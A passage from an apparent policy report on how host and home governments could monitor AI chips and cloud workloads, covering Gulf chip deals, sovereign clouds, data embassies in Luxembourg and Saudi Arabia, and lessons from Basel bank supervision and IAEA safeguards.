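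The ambassador's promise of oversight by both governments is better for the host, but it applies to approved Emirati organisations that acquire American technology. The UAE would have a role in overseeing G42, which it already has many ways to influence, but no clear role in overseeing Microsoft. Its inspectors might also find it difficult to report a serious breach by G42, even with full access to the records, because the national security adviser controls the company.

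The common operating picture could leave the UAE government knowing less than its American partner, because the embassy describes only Americans as receiving the real-time view. G42 runs the system and could presumably show Emirati officials the same view, but federal ministries would depend on the company's goodwill. The UAE could reasonably ask for equal access, since the embassy says the system is meant to detect violations of Emirati law as well as American law.

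The working group may be the UAE's best opportunity to request audit results or a count of the chips at American-run sites, because both governments sit on it and it has a mandate to monitor progress. The United States might agree, particularly if it wanted the UAE's help in tracing a missing shipment, but no published document requires it to.

Saudi officials have even weaker grounds for demanding information. Published descriptions of the agreements mention a Saudi duty to protect American technology but no right to learn how operators and their customers use it. Officials can still ask Humain, which the state owns, but they have no comparable leverage over Google.

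Unlike outside readers, officials in both countries should be able to get copies of what their governments signed from their own foreign ministries. Before drafting a new demand for information, an official should ask for the text and check whether it covers American operators as well as local ones, and whether it entitles her government to the auditors' reports.

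## Sovereign clouds and data embassies

Governments can also build control into the computing service to depend less on promises between companies. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service with extra legal, staffing or technical controls for the host government or its local customers. With a data embassy, the host instead agrees to keep its officials or its law out of all or part of a data center. Abu Dhabi is buying a sovereign cloud for its own government, while Saudi Arabia has proposed data embassies to attract foreign governments and companies.

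### What a sovereign cloud adds

Companies use the word "sovereign" for very different products. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, divides digital sovereignty into three requirements: state control over its data, trustworthy organisations to run the systems, and suppliers that no foreign government can force to cut off the service. A cloud whose data never leaves Abu Dhabi could meet the first requirement and still stop working if the US government ordered Microsoft to withdraw its support.

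Most sovereign clouds combine some of these controls:

- The data stays in the country, including backups and, for AI, the processing as well as the stored files.
- A local organisation holds the encryption keys.
- Local staff, ideally with security clearances, run the service.
- A local official has to approve any access by the operator's own engineers.
- The system logs each access, and a local authority can read the logs.

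Suppose a database at Abu Dhabi's health department fails, and the only engineer who can repair it is in Ireland. She sends a request that identifies the machine and the fault, and an official in Abu Dhabi grants her access that expires after two hours. The system records every command she types, so any copying of patient files should appear in the log.

The operator usually wrote the software that enforces the approvals and keeps the logs. A flaw or a malicious update could bypass both. Microsoft gives ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, secure read-only access to some of its source code, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a May 2026 hearing. That helps, but reading part of the code doesn't prove that a particular data center is running the same version.

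France has gone further by having local companies run the American technology. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which offers Microsoft's services from systems physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told the hearing that her company had no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it. Google has a similar arrangement with S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat there but no vote or veto.

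S3NS has qualified for SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security certificate, which also requires protection from non-European laws. A Google executive told the hearing that his company couldn't qualify on its own because it is American. Richard cites the French national auditor's finding that certified services cost 25% to 40% more than uncertified ones from the same provider.

France also failed to persuade the rest of the European Union to adopt its approach. It wanted the highest level of a planned EU cloud certificate to require immunity from foreign law, and a working draft included this in 2023. Germany moved away from the idea after Amazon announced a €7.8 billion "sovereign" cloud on German soil, and the requirement was gone from the drafts by April 2024. A Gulf government that demands the same terms should expect similar pressure, since it also wants the operator's money.

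### Abu Dhabi's service and Microsoft Copilot

In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi government agreed with Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud company, to build a sovereign cloud for more than 11 million digital interactions a day between the government, residents and businesses. Core42's encryption layer on top of Azure lets government departments use much of Microsoft's software without building their own cloud.

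Microsoft has also promised in-country processing for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. In late 2025 it said this would be available to qualifying Emirati organisations from early 2026, in data centers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and under the oversight of the country's cybersecurity authorities.

Processing data in the country is a bigger commitment than storing it there. When a civil servant asks Copilot to summarise a contract, the service finds the relevant files, sends their text to an AI model with her question, and returns the answer. If the files are in Dubai but the model is in Europe, the text of the contract still leaves the country. With in-country processing, the model runs in the UAE too. The cybersecurity authorities probably oversee this by setting security requirements and checking compliance, which doesn't require monitoring civil servants' questions in real time.

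Before relying on either service, an official should find out who controls the encryption keys. This has become more urgent for Core42, which may have to become a US company to keep its licence-free access to chips. If it does, and it holds a department's keys, a US court could order it to produce whatever data it can decrypt. The department would be much less exposed if it held the keys itself.

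A sovereign cloud may also make local customers easier for their own government to monitor. An Emirati bank that moved its data from Microsoft's ordinary service to Core42's might be safer from an American court order. But if Core42 held the encryption keys, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser could decrypt the bank's data.

### Why the host sees only its own workloads

A government that buys a sovereign cloud can see in detail how its own departments use it. It can list the machines each department rents, see which employees opened a file, and read the access requests from Microsoft's engineers. It can also tell whether a department is training a model, because it can ask the department, which has to answer.

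Abu Dhabi's controls don't extend to other customers. Cloud companies give each customer a separate account, with its own keys and logs, because customers insist on it. If a software company from California rents ten thousand chips in the same building, its machines don't appear in Abu Dhabi's list, and Abu Dhabi's keys can't decrypt its files. Microsoft's engineers can also work on the California company's account without an Emirati official's approval.

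The government's own work would also probably be a tiny part of what the chips in the country can do. Eleven million interactions a day is an average of about 127 a second. Suppose every one of them used an AI model with 100 billion parameters to process 1,000 tokens. Such a model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token:

- 127 × 1,000 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- at 40% of an H100's peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, this is the work of about 64 chips

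Microsoft's licences through September 2025 covered the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s. Even if busy hours and inefficient software multiplied the government's needs by ten, it would use about 2.5% of that capacity. Perfect logs for the government's own cloud would not cover the other 97.5%.

Local staff are a partial exception. People who maintain the hardware for all of an operator's customers can see how many racks are busy, and Core42 knows who its own clients are. But staff learn this as employees of the company, and the logs a government gets as a customer don't include it.

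### Microsoft's testimony in France

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without France's agreement. He replied in French, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to the inquiry's summary, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he was under oath. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

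Carniaux described what American law could require and didn't say that it had ever happened. De Bilbao told the National Assembly, also under oath, that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. That testimony helps gauge the risk, but it can't bind a future American judge. The UAE also has less protection than France in one respect, because it can't rely on European data-protection law.

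De Bilbao correctly emphasised that the CLOUD Act requires probable cause for the contents of a customer's files, but her account of the safeguards was incomplete. The standards for account and usage records are lower. Richard adds that section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant. Congress has to renew that power periodically, so a host should check its current terms.

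She also said first that Microsoft systematically contests demands for customers' data, and then that it contests demands that are imprecise, excessive or in conflict with another country's law. Under the second version, Microsoft might not contest a narrow, valid order. An Emirati department should ask which version applies and get the promise in its contract.

Leaving a cloud provider can be hard, as the inquiry's own example shows. In 2019 France put its national health data platform on Azure, in what was supposed to be a two-year arrangement. The platform was still there in July 2025, and the inquiry thought a move to a sovereign provider was still distant and would cost much more than choosing one at the start. M42, G42's healthcare company, could face the same problem with its genetic data if it became a large Azure customer.

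### What locally held keys can prevent

De Bilbao said that Microsoft doesn't give authorities its customers' encryption keys or any way around its protections. But if Microsoft can open a customer's file itself, it can still obey an order by handing over the readable file and keeping the key. Customers therefore need to know whether Microsoft can open their files.

Cloud services usually encrypt each file with its own data key and encrypt that data key with a master key. To open the file, the service sends the encrypted data key to a key store, which checks the request and returns the data key decrypted. Whoever controls the master key can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or make every file unreadable by destroying the master key. The protection this provides depends on where the master key is held.

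| Who holds the master key | What an American order to the operator could produce |
|---|---|
| The operator | Readable files |
| The customer, in the operator's key store | Encrypted files, or readable ones if the operator can make the store release the key |
| The customer, on its own equipment | Encrypted files, though the data may be readable while a job is running |
| The customer, with confidential computing | Encrypted files, as long as the hardware protection works |

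In all four cases, the operator can still hand over its own account and usage records.

According to Richard, ANSSI doesn't think encryption is enough to protect data from foreign laws, mainly because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too. This is a good objection to the second row of the table but a weaker one to the last two. If a department keeps its keys in its own building in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft can't read its stored files.

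Data that the department wants to use is harder to protect. Copilot has to read a contract to summarise it, so the key holder must let the service open the file. While the file is open, an operator that controls the machine could copy the text unless the department uses confidential computing. Some cloud features may also not work with the customer's own keys. The department should test the services it plans to use before it buys equipment to manage its own keys.

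Encryption keys can't stop a foreign government from cutting off the service. The French inquiry rejected even Bleu as a long-term answer because its American supplier could withdraw the technology. Microsoft and Google now offer clouds that work entirely disconnected from the provider's network. These should keep running for a while after a cut-off, but the customer has to install updates itself and may have to do without repairs and new models.

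A disconnected cloud can also make it harder for the United States to monitor how American chips are used. If the Emirati government ran a few thousand of them in a sealed system, Microsoft might see nothing after delivery, and US officials would have to ask for a visit or rely on Emirati reports. The US government could reasonably ask for regular usage totals in exchange for the chips, and the UAE could provide these without revealing what its ministries were working on.

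### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg so that the state can keep functioning if its systems at home are disrupted. The two governments signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament voted for it that November, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023). The agreement's preamble states that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, isn't a sufficient legal basis for hosting data.

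Under its agreement with Estonia, Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data center, and Estonia owns the equipment in it. Article 3 makes the space inviolable, so Luxembourg can't search it or seize anything from it. No Luxembourg official, including a judge or police officer, may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. Article 5 protects the equipment from every form of legal process, and Article 6 gives the data the status of Estonian state archives.

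Luxembourg still has to provide the space in full working order and protect it as well as it protects its own. If a disaster interrupts communications, it must give the data embassy the same priority as a diplomatic mission. Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government IT center, described the service as data center hosting "along with immunity", which he called the innovative part (Euronews, 2019).

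International and EU law govern the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law. The agreement doesn't say that Estonian law replaces Luxembourg law inside the room. As in an ordinary embassy, the host's law presumably still applies, but the host can't send anyone in to enforce it. An Estonian technician who used the servers for fraud could be breaking Luxembourg law even though the police couldn't seize the evidence.

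Luxembourg also has some ways to know what is in the data embassy. Article 1 defines the protected equipment as the assets "used for the storage of data" that the two governments' IT authorities agree on, so Luxembourg should have a list. Article 7 bans any use that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law, and training a large AI model would be hard to fit within that purpose. The landlord would also notice the training, because it would need far more electricity than storing a small country's records.

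If Luxembourg suspected a breach, it couldn't inspect the room. It would have to negotiate and then go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. After it ends, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative. If nobody could identify one, perhaps because another country had occupied Estonia, Luxembourg would have to protect the archives as it does its own until it could give them to a legal representative of the Estonian state.

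### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

The Saudi communications regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and accepted comments until 14 May. A CMS guide to Saudi AI law, still current in May 2026, said the kingdom had not enacted the draft. An official should check whether that has changed before relying on the draft.

The draft is much broader than the Estonian agreement because it would open data embassies to companies as well as governments. Despite its title, it has little to do with AI. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) found that the term appears nowhere else in the text, which refers to "advanced technologies" instead. A hub could be a whole data center or a clearly separated part of one.

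| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A foreign government, the "guest country" | A company acting as approved operator | An approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Legal basis | Agreement between the two governments | Agreement between the governments, plus arrangements for the operator | Approval by the Saudi authority |
| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's, though accounts differ | For customers' content, the law of the country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
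| Immunity | Similar to an embassy's | Possibly similar | None described |

A private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement. The guest country would use it only for its own data and services, and its staff would have immunities set out in the agreement. The guest country would also be responsible for ensuring the hub complied with international law, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

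It is less clear which law governs extended hubs. According to CMS, the guest country's law governs them, but EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom* says that the operator would have to comply with Saudi law. Both could be right if the guest country's law governed the data and Saudi law governed the operator. The final law should settle this, because operators need to know whether they have to respond to requests from CST.

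The virtual hub would matter most to a company such as Google or Microsoft. Under the draft, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, content that a customer stores or processes there would be "subject to the exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated country's courts and authorities. Bird & Bird's *KSA* explains that those courts could order the provider to preserve, produce or disclose the content, and CMS adds that Saudi authorities would help enforce the orders.

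The designated country is the customer's, which may differ from the operator's. Suppose Google's Saudi subsidiary ran a virtual hub and rented chips to a Japanese carmaker. Japanese law would govern the carmaker's designs, and the United States would have no role under the Saudi law. Saudi Arabia can limit what its own courts do, but it can't waive another country's law, so Google's headquarters would still have to obey a valid American court order.

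This could also cause trouble with Washington. If a Chinese company rented chips in a virtual hub and Saudi Arabia accepted China as the designated country, a Chinese court could issue binding orders about data on American hardware in Riyadh. The orders wouldn't transfer any chips, but US officials would probably object, and they could use the conditions of Humain's chip licence to stop it from serving such a customer.

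### What Saudi Arabia would keep, and how a hub would end

The Saudi government would still have considerable power over all three kinds of hub. In a virtual hub, the government could "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing a customer's content might harm the kingdom or another state, Pinsent Masons reports. It could also intervene directly in a hub's operations in an emergency, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. Private and extended hubs would also have to meet cybersecurity and data-protection standards, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub law*.

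Saudi courts would lose jurisdiction over the content of customers' data in virtual hubs. They would presumably keep it over the provider's taxes, staff and building, since these aren't customer content. The cabinet would choose the authority in charge, which could be CST, the national data and AI authority or another body. A regulator that already registers data centers would have an advantage, because it could compare a hub's declarations with its own records.

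The cabinet could end a hub to protect national security or if the kingdom no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. A private or extended hub would then keep its privileges for a period set in the agreement between the governments. For virtual hubs, Al Tamimi & Company (2025) gives the example of a 120-day transition period. Estonia would get 24 months.

Customers would probably have enough time to move their data. A connection of 100 gigabits a second carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, or about 130 million gigabytes in 120 days at full speed. Finding ten thousand spare chips in another country at four months' notice would be much harder. A company in the middle of a long training run might have to stop, so it should negotiate a longer transition before starting the run.

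### Bahrain's 2018 cloud law

Bahrain tried a version of the virtual hub seven years earlier. Under its Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, data that foreign cloud customers keep in Bahraini data centers is subject to the law and courts of the customer's own country. Bahrain gives up authority over the data but keeps it over the building, which does not become an embassy.

Saudi Arabia's draft would add private and extended hubs, which need an agreement between governments. Bahrain's approach is simpler for a company because the customer's country doesn't have to negotiate a treaty first. But it also gives the customer less protection, since Bahraini police can enter the data center without asking a foreign ambassador when they are investigating other matters, such as a theft of the chips.

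Bahrain's decree has the advantage of being law, but it was designed for stored data. An email archive has an owner in a particular country, whose courts have an obvious interest in it. Training a model on ten thousand chips raises different concerns, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and those concerns extend beyond the country where the customer is registered.

### How each arrangement affects monitoring

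A state that hosts a data embassy mainly gives up the power to search it. The host would therefore lose some of its ability to monitor the facility and most of its legal access to information about workloads. It can keep more of its access to information about customers and total computing, depending on who signs the agreement and when.

| Arrangement | Facility monitoring | Customer monitoring | Workload monitoring |
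|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud for the host government | As the contract allows | Its own departments | Its own departments' jobs |
| Estonia–Luxembourg | Lease, power supply and agreed equipment; entry by consent | One known customer, Estonia | Only what Estonia chooses to show |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | Power supply and whatever the agreement adds | One known guest government | Only what the guest chooses to show |
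| Saudi extended hub (draft) | Power supply and whatever the agreement or approval adds | The operator, and its users if the terms require it | Usage totals if the terms require them |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Probably the same as an ordinary data center | The provider's customer list, if approval requires it | Probably usage totals, but not content |

The virtual hub's last entry depends on how the draft law defines customer content. Pinsent Masons describes customer content as the software, data, text, images and similar material that customers or their users store, transmit or process. Google's own record that an account used 8,000 chips for six weeks doesn't fit that description well, so the Saudi authority could argue that it may still ask for the record. A customer might reply that the record reveals what the customer was doing. Saudi Arabia could avoid the dispute by excluding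 billing and usage records from the definition before it enacts the law.

If it did, a regulator might learn more from a virtual hub than from an ordinary cloud data center. The provider would need specific approval, which the authority could make conditional on a monthly count of chips and the names of its largest customers. This would be easier than stretching telecoms law to cover AI training.

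For a private hub, the host would have to rely on what it could measure from outside. A guest country's hub with a 50 MW supply could run 25,000 to 29,000 H100s at 1.7 to 2 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier for Microsoft's sites. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform about 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 98 to 116 days. The host could report that the hub had the capacity for about three such runs a year with those chips, or more with newer ones, but not whether any had taken place.

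A meter that takes rapid readings of the power supply might detect the regular fluctuations of a training run without anyone entering the hub. This method has not yet been proven at a real data center, and the guest country might object that it amounts to spying on an embassy. The host and guest countries would be wise to agree on the meter, and on who may see its readings, before the guest starts using the hub.

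### Whether the host could report compute

A future treaty might require countries to report the number of AI chips on their territory or any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A host with a sovereign cloud could easily report its own government's use, but it would have to get everyone else's figures from the operators. Virtual hubs wouldn't make this much harder as long as the provider's usage records stayed under Saudi law.

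A private hub could bring the host's treaty obligations into conflict. Under the law of treaties, an agreement with one government doesn't cancel what a country owes to others. If Saudi Arabia first promised other countries a report on every large training run and then promised a guest country complete secrecy, it would have to break one of those promises. Its own AI hub law wouldn't excuse the breach.

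The guest country could report the runs itself, and the draft already makes it responsible for the hub's compliance with international law. This would work if the guest had joined the treaty. Otherwise, a developer could escape reporting by using its government's hub in Saudi Arabia, much as a shipowner can avoid strict rules by registering a ship in a lenient country.

Saudi Arabia could prevent this by putting a few terms in every agreement for a private hub:

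- the guest declares the number and type of chips before installing them;
- the host keeps a meter on the power supply, outside the protected area;
- the guest tells the host or the treaty's secretariat about any training run above the threshold;
- if the declaration and the meter don't match, both countries send inspectors together.

The equipment clause in the Luxembourg agreement is a useful precedent for the declaration, because Estonia accepted it without giving up its immunity. Joint inspections would be harder for guest states to accept. A state that stored its tax records and diplomatic messages in the same hub as its AI cluster would have good reason to refuse them, so governments should keep large AI clusters in a separate building from their archives.

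### The case for data embassies and the objections

Ksenia Andreeva, a partner at Morgan Lewis, argues in the firm's *Practitioner Perspective* (2025) that the Saudi model could be an important alternative to data localisation, which requires data to stay in its country of origin and can be expensive and burdensome. A small country could store its data abroad, where electricity is cheap and chips are plentiful, while keeping it under its own law. Saudi Arabia would gain investment that might otherwise go to the UAE or Malaysia.

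The host may also be giving up less than it seems to. A Saudi official has little chance of reading a foreign customer's encrypted job, so the kingdom gives up little by offering not to try. That offer may still matter a great deal to a customer who worries about government surveillance.

This argument is most convincing for data embassies like Estonia's, where the host state knows and trusts its only guest and has agreed to the equipment.

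The argument is weaker for a commercial hub with hundreds of customers. A host that waived criminal searches would have trouble investigating a customer who used the chips to attack a hospital in another country. The draft would let Saudi Arabia act on a reasonable suspicion of harmful content, but the government might need a search to establish that its suspicion was reasonable.

Customers worry instead that the host state could intervene too easily. The Saudi cabinet could end a hub to protect national security, which it would presumably define for itself. CMS warns companies that Saudi authorities could intervene in a virtual hub at any time if they thought an activity threatened the national interest. Narrowing these powers would reassure customers but make misuse harder to stop. As a compromise, Saudi Arabia could require a judge's written order, with immediate notice to the customer's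 government, before anyone accessed the data.

The United States could also object, because its officials need the host's consent to inspect American chips abroad, and in a private hub they would need the guest country's consent as well. BIS could make the guest's consent a condition of the chip licence, in which case a guest that refused would get no advanced chips for its data embassy.

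## Dividing monitoring duties between host and home

The published terms of the Gulf agreements don't settle which government has to count the chips at a site such as Microsoft's in Ajman, or which one has to know who rents them. A treaty or a new bilateral agreement could settle both questions in advance. Its drafters would have four basic rules to choose from:

- the host state monitors everything on its territory;
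- the home state monitors its companies wherever they operate;
- both states monitor everything and share what they find;
- each state takes the functions it can perform.

### Testing the four rules

Making the host responsible for all monitoring is simple. A chip can be in only one country at a time, so every chip would have exactly one monitor, and the UAE could send inspectors to Ajman without asking anyone. But the UAE can't send officers to Redmond to read Microsoft's customer records, and if a developer split a training run between Texas and Ajman, Emirati officials would see only the Ajman part. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with less stringent oversight, and some hosts might monitor less strictly to attract data centers. The United States would probably keep questioning Microsoft anyway, so the rule might not prevent duplication.

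A home-state monitor could add the Texas and Ajman parts together, because Microsoft keeps both sets of records. But hosts would depend heavily on two governments. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators and found that the Americans had all of the investment value in 26 countries and the Chinese in eight. Under this rule, China would monitor Huawei's cloud in Saudi Arabia, which wouldn't reassure the US government. The rule also fails when nobody knows who the operator is, or when its home state has little interest in monitoring it. American officials would still need Emirati consent to enter a data hall in Ajman.

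If both states monitored everything, one might catch the other's mistakes. But Microsoft would have to answer two sets of questions, perhaps counting its chips in A100 equivalents for one government and in servers for the other. The governments would also have trouble sharing their findings, because US law generally keeps licence information confidential and the host may have its own secrecy rules. Some checks might also go undone, because each government could assume the other was doing them.

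Dividing the work by function avoids most of this. The host would count chips, for example, and the home state would check customers. Problems would arise where the functions meet, such as when a shipment has left the exporter's records but hasn't entered the host's. The drafters would also have to revise the division as monitoring methods improved. It still looks like the best of the four approaches, but bank supervisors tried a similar division in the 1970s and 1980s and missed a very large fraud.

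### How the Basel Committee divided bank supervision

A bank with offices abroad raises much the same question as a cloud company. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, first set out guidelines for cooperation in its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat. It replaced them with its *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983). By then the central bank governors behind the committee had accepted consolidated supervision, the principle that a supervisor can't judge a bank without examining its business worldwide.

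The 1983 text's two basic principles are that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. It divides the work between host and home authorities according to the legal form of the foreign office and the kind of risk. The office may be a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company that the parent owns. The risk may concern solvency, which means having enough assets to cover what the bank owes, or liquidity, which means having enough cash to pay on time.

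| | Solvency | Liquidity | Foreign exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly home | Host at first, with home involved | Both |
| Subsidiary | Both | Mainly host | Both |
| Joint venture | Normally the country of incorporation | Country of incorporation | Both |

The reasoning behind the table is practical. A branch in Singapore can't be solvent if its parent in London is bankrupt, so the British supervisor should judge its solvency. The Singaporean supervisor knows the local money market, so it should normally monitor whether the branch can pay its bills this week.

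The principles also address inadequate supervision. A host that can't supervise an office adequately should tell the home authority, which should either extend its supervision or discourage the bank from staying. A host that considers the home authority inadequate should discourage the bank from operating there, forbid it to do so if the host has that power, or impose conditions. Each authority must warn the other about serious problems, and the host must do so immediately.

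About 75 countries outside the Basel Committee broadly endorsed the principles in 1984, according to the committee's *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1990). But the principles were recommendations that nobody could enforce.

### How BCCI escaped supervision

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, according to Hong Kong's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor*. BCCI ran most of its global business from London.

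*The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, describes how each authority had a reason to leave supervision to another. Luxembourg didn't supervise the whole group because BCCI did no banking business there. The Cayman Islands attracted banks by not regulating them. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. BCCI also used two auditors, one for each half of the group, so neither saw all of its accounts.

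Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a joint "college" in 1988 to coordinate their supervision of BCCI, but the authorities still didn't share important information. In early 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England about large losses and evidence of fraud. According to the Senate investigators, the Bank tried to keep BCCI operating and withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991, after a local prosecutor in Manhattan with no supervisory duty had forced them to act.

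The investigators may have been a little gentler on the Federal Reserve than on the Bank of England, since the Federal Reserve had been unusually helpful to them. But they criticised both, and the main facts about BCCI's structure don't depend on who deserves more blame.

Abu Dhabi's government and royal family were BCCI's majority shareholders. In April 1990 Abu Dhabi agreed to guarantee BCCI's losses, and the Bank of England let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi. The Senate report says Abu Dhabi later withheld the records and witnesses from British and American criminal investigators. The UAE has a similar conflict of interest in overseeing G42, and the United States would acquire one if it took a stake in the company. A sensible agreement would therefore require copies of the important records to stay in both countries.

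An AI company could easily end up with a structure like BCCI's. Suppose a cloud company incorporates in Delaware, keeps its managers in Abu Dhabi and puts its chips in Johor. American officials might consider it an Emirati company, Emirati officials might say the chips were in Malaysia, and Malaysian officials might assume that the Americans were checking the customers.

### What the 1992 standards changed

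The committee turned some of its recommendations into minimum standards a year after BCCI closed. Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), supervisors expect each other to observe four rules:

- A home authority that can actually do the job must supervise the whole group.
- Both the home and host authorities must consent before a bank opens a foreign office.
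- The home authority must be able to gather information from that office, by on-site examination or other means.
- If a bank doesn't meet these standards, the host can restrict it or keep it out.

If the home authority won't try to meet the standards, the host can still admit the bank, but only if it takes sole responsibility for adequately supervising the local office. The two authorities can also agree to divide supervisory duties differently from the Concordat. If neither says anything, the Concordat's division applies, and each is treated as having accepted its duties. This default closed one of the gaps that let BCCI avoid supervision.

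Critics doubted that the change went far enough. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the standards didn't significantly improve regulation and had gaps that banks could still use. *International Banking*, a 1994 report by the US government's auditors, described coordination between national supervisors as purely voluntary. The standards caused enough practical problems that a working group made 29 further recommendations in the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996).

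The 1992 test would be useful to a data center's host because it lets the host judge the home state as well. The UAE could fairly ask whether the United States is a capable monitor of Microsoft's Emirati sites, since the July 2026 export rule doesn't require Microsoft to report who rents its chips there. If the UAE decided it wasn't, it could make the next 200 MW conditional on better reports from Microsoft. But a host that depends on American chips would find it hard to threaten to keep American companies out.

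One weakness of the comparison with banking is that home and host bank supervisors mostly share the goal of keeping the bank alive. With a data center, the United States is partly concerned that chips might be diverted through the host country, while the host may worry about American access to its data.

The distinction between branches and subsidiaries also matters less than in banking. If Microsoft keeps its billing records in Redmond, they are there whether its Emirati business is a branch or a subsidiary. Finally, a bad loan made by a foreign branch eventually appears as a loss in the parent bank's accounts, whereas a dangerous training run appears in Microsoft's accounts as ordinary customer revenue.

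### The nuclear formula of territory, jurisdiction and control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for the agreements required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has each signing state accept these checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

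The three parts overlap on purpose. A reactor in the country is covered because of where it is. A laboratory that the state ran in another country would be covered because the state controlled it, so a state can't escape its duties by moving the work abroad.

Each state must keep accounts of its nuclear material. The IAEA uses those accounts and avoids repeating the state's work, but it also takes its own measurements. When material moves to another country, the IAEA records the transfer and ends its checks under the sender's agreement only once the receiving state has assumed responsibility. A similar handover rule would have been useful for the servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia.

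Chip accounts could work in much the same way. Suppose the Ajman site starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 10,000 more, sends 2,000 to another site, and sends 225 failed chips to be destroyed. It should have 57,775 left. If inspectors find only 57,575, the operator has to explain what happened to the missing 200. This is easier than accounting for uranium, because chips can be counted one by one, while uranium gets stuck in pipes and has to be measured with some error.

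Even an accurate count of declared chips won't reveal a hidden site. The IAEA had the same problem with nuclear material, and experience in North Korea helped show that inspectors also had to look for what states hadn't declared. A later IAEA paper explains that the agency's board approved an additional protocol in 1997 that requires states to declare more. The host state would probably be best placed to look for undeclared data centers, because it can check its electricity records for large unregistered consumers.

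The nuclear model fits compute badly in other ways. Someone who wants to use uranium has to possess it, but a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Johor without moving it. Because the chip isn't transferred to the customer's country, no receiving state ever assumes responsibility for it. An inspector could also find every chip in its declared place and still miss a prohibited training run.

The formula's overlap also causes problems when a foreign company runs the site. Microsoft's cluster in Ajman is on UAE territory, and the United States claims jurisdiction over Microsoft, so both states could owe a declaration for the same chips. The IAEA uses its record of transfers to help determine who is responsible for nuclear material, but no such body exists for compute. The model agreement is also for states without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't bind the United States, which would be the most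 important home state in any agreement on compute.

### Who would declare a foreign-owned cluster under draft AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent draft agreement. Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist, but their draft shows how a treaty might word a host's duties.

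Article I requires each country to prevent such development "within their borders and jurisdictions". The articles that set out the practical duties omit the reference to borders. Article V requires each country to ensure that "within their jurisdiction, all covered chip clusters" are in declared facilities open to monitoring. A covered cluster is anything larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so every AI data center would count. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would then update it at least every 90 days.

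Article IV requires a country to report in advance any training run above 10^22 FLOP "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP.

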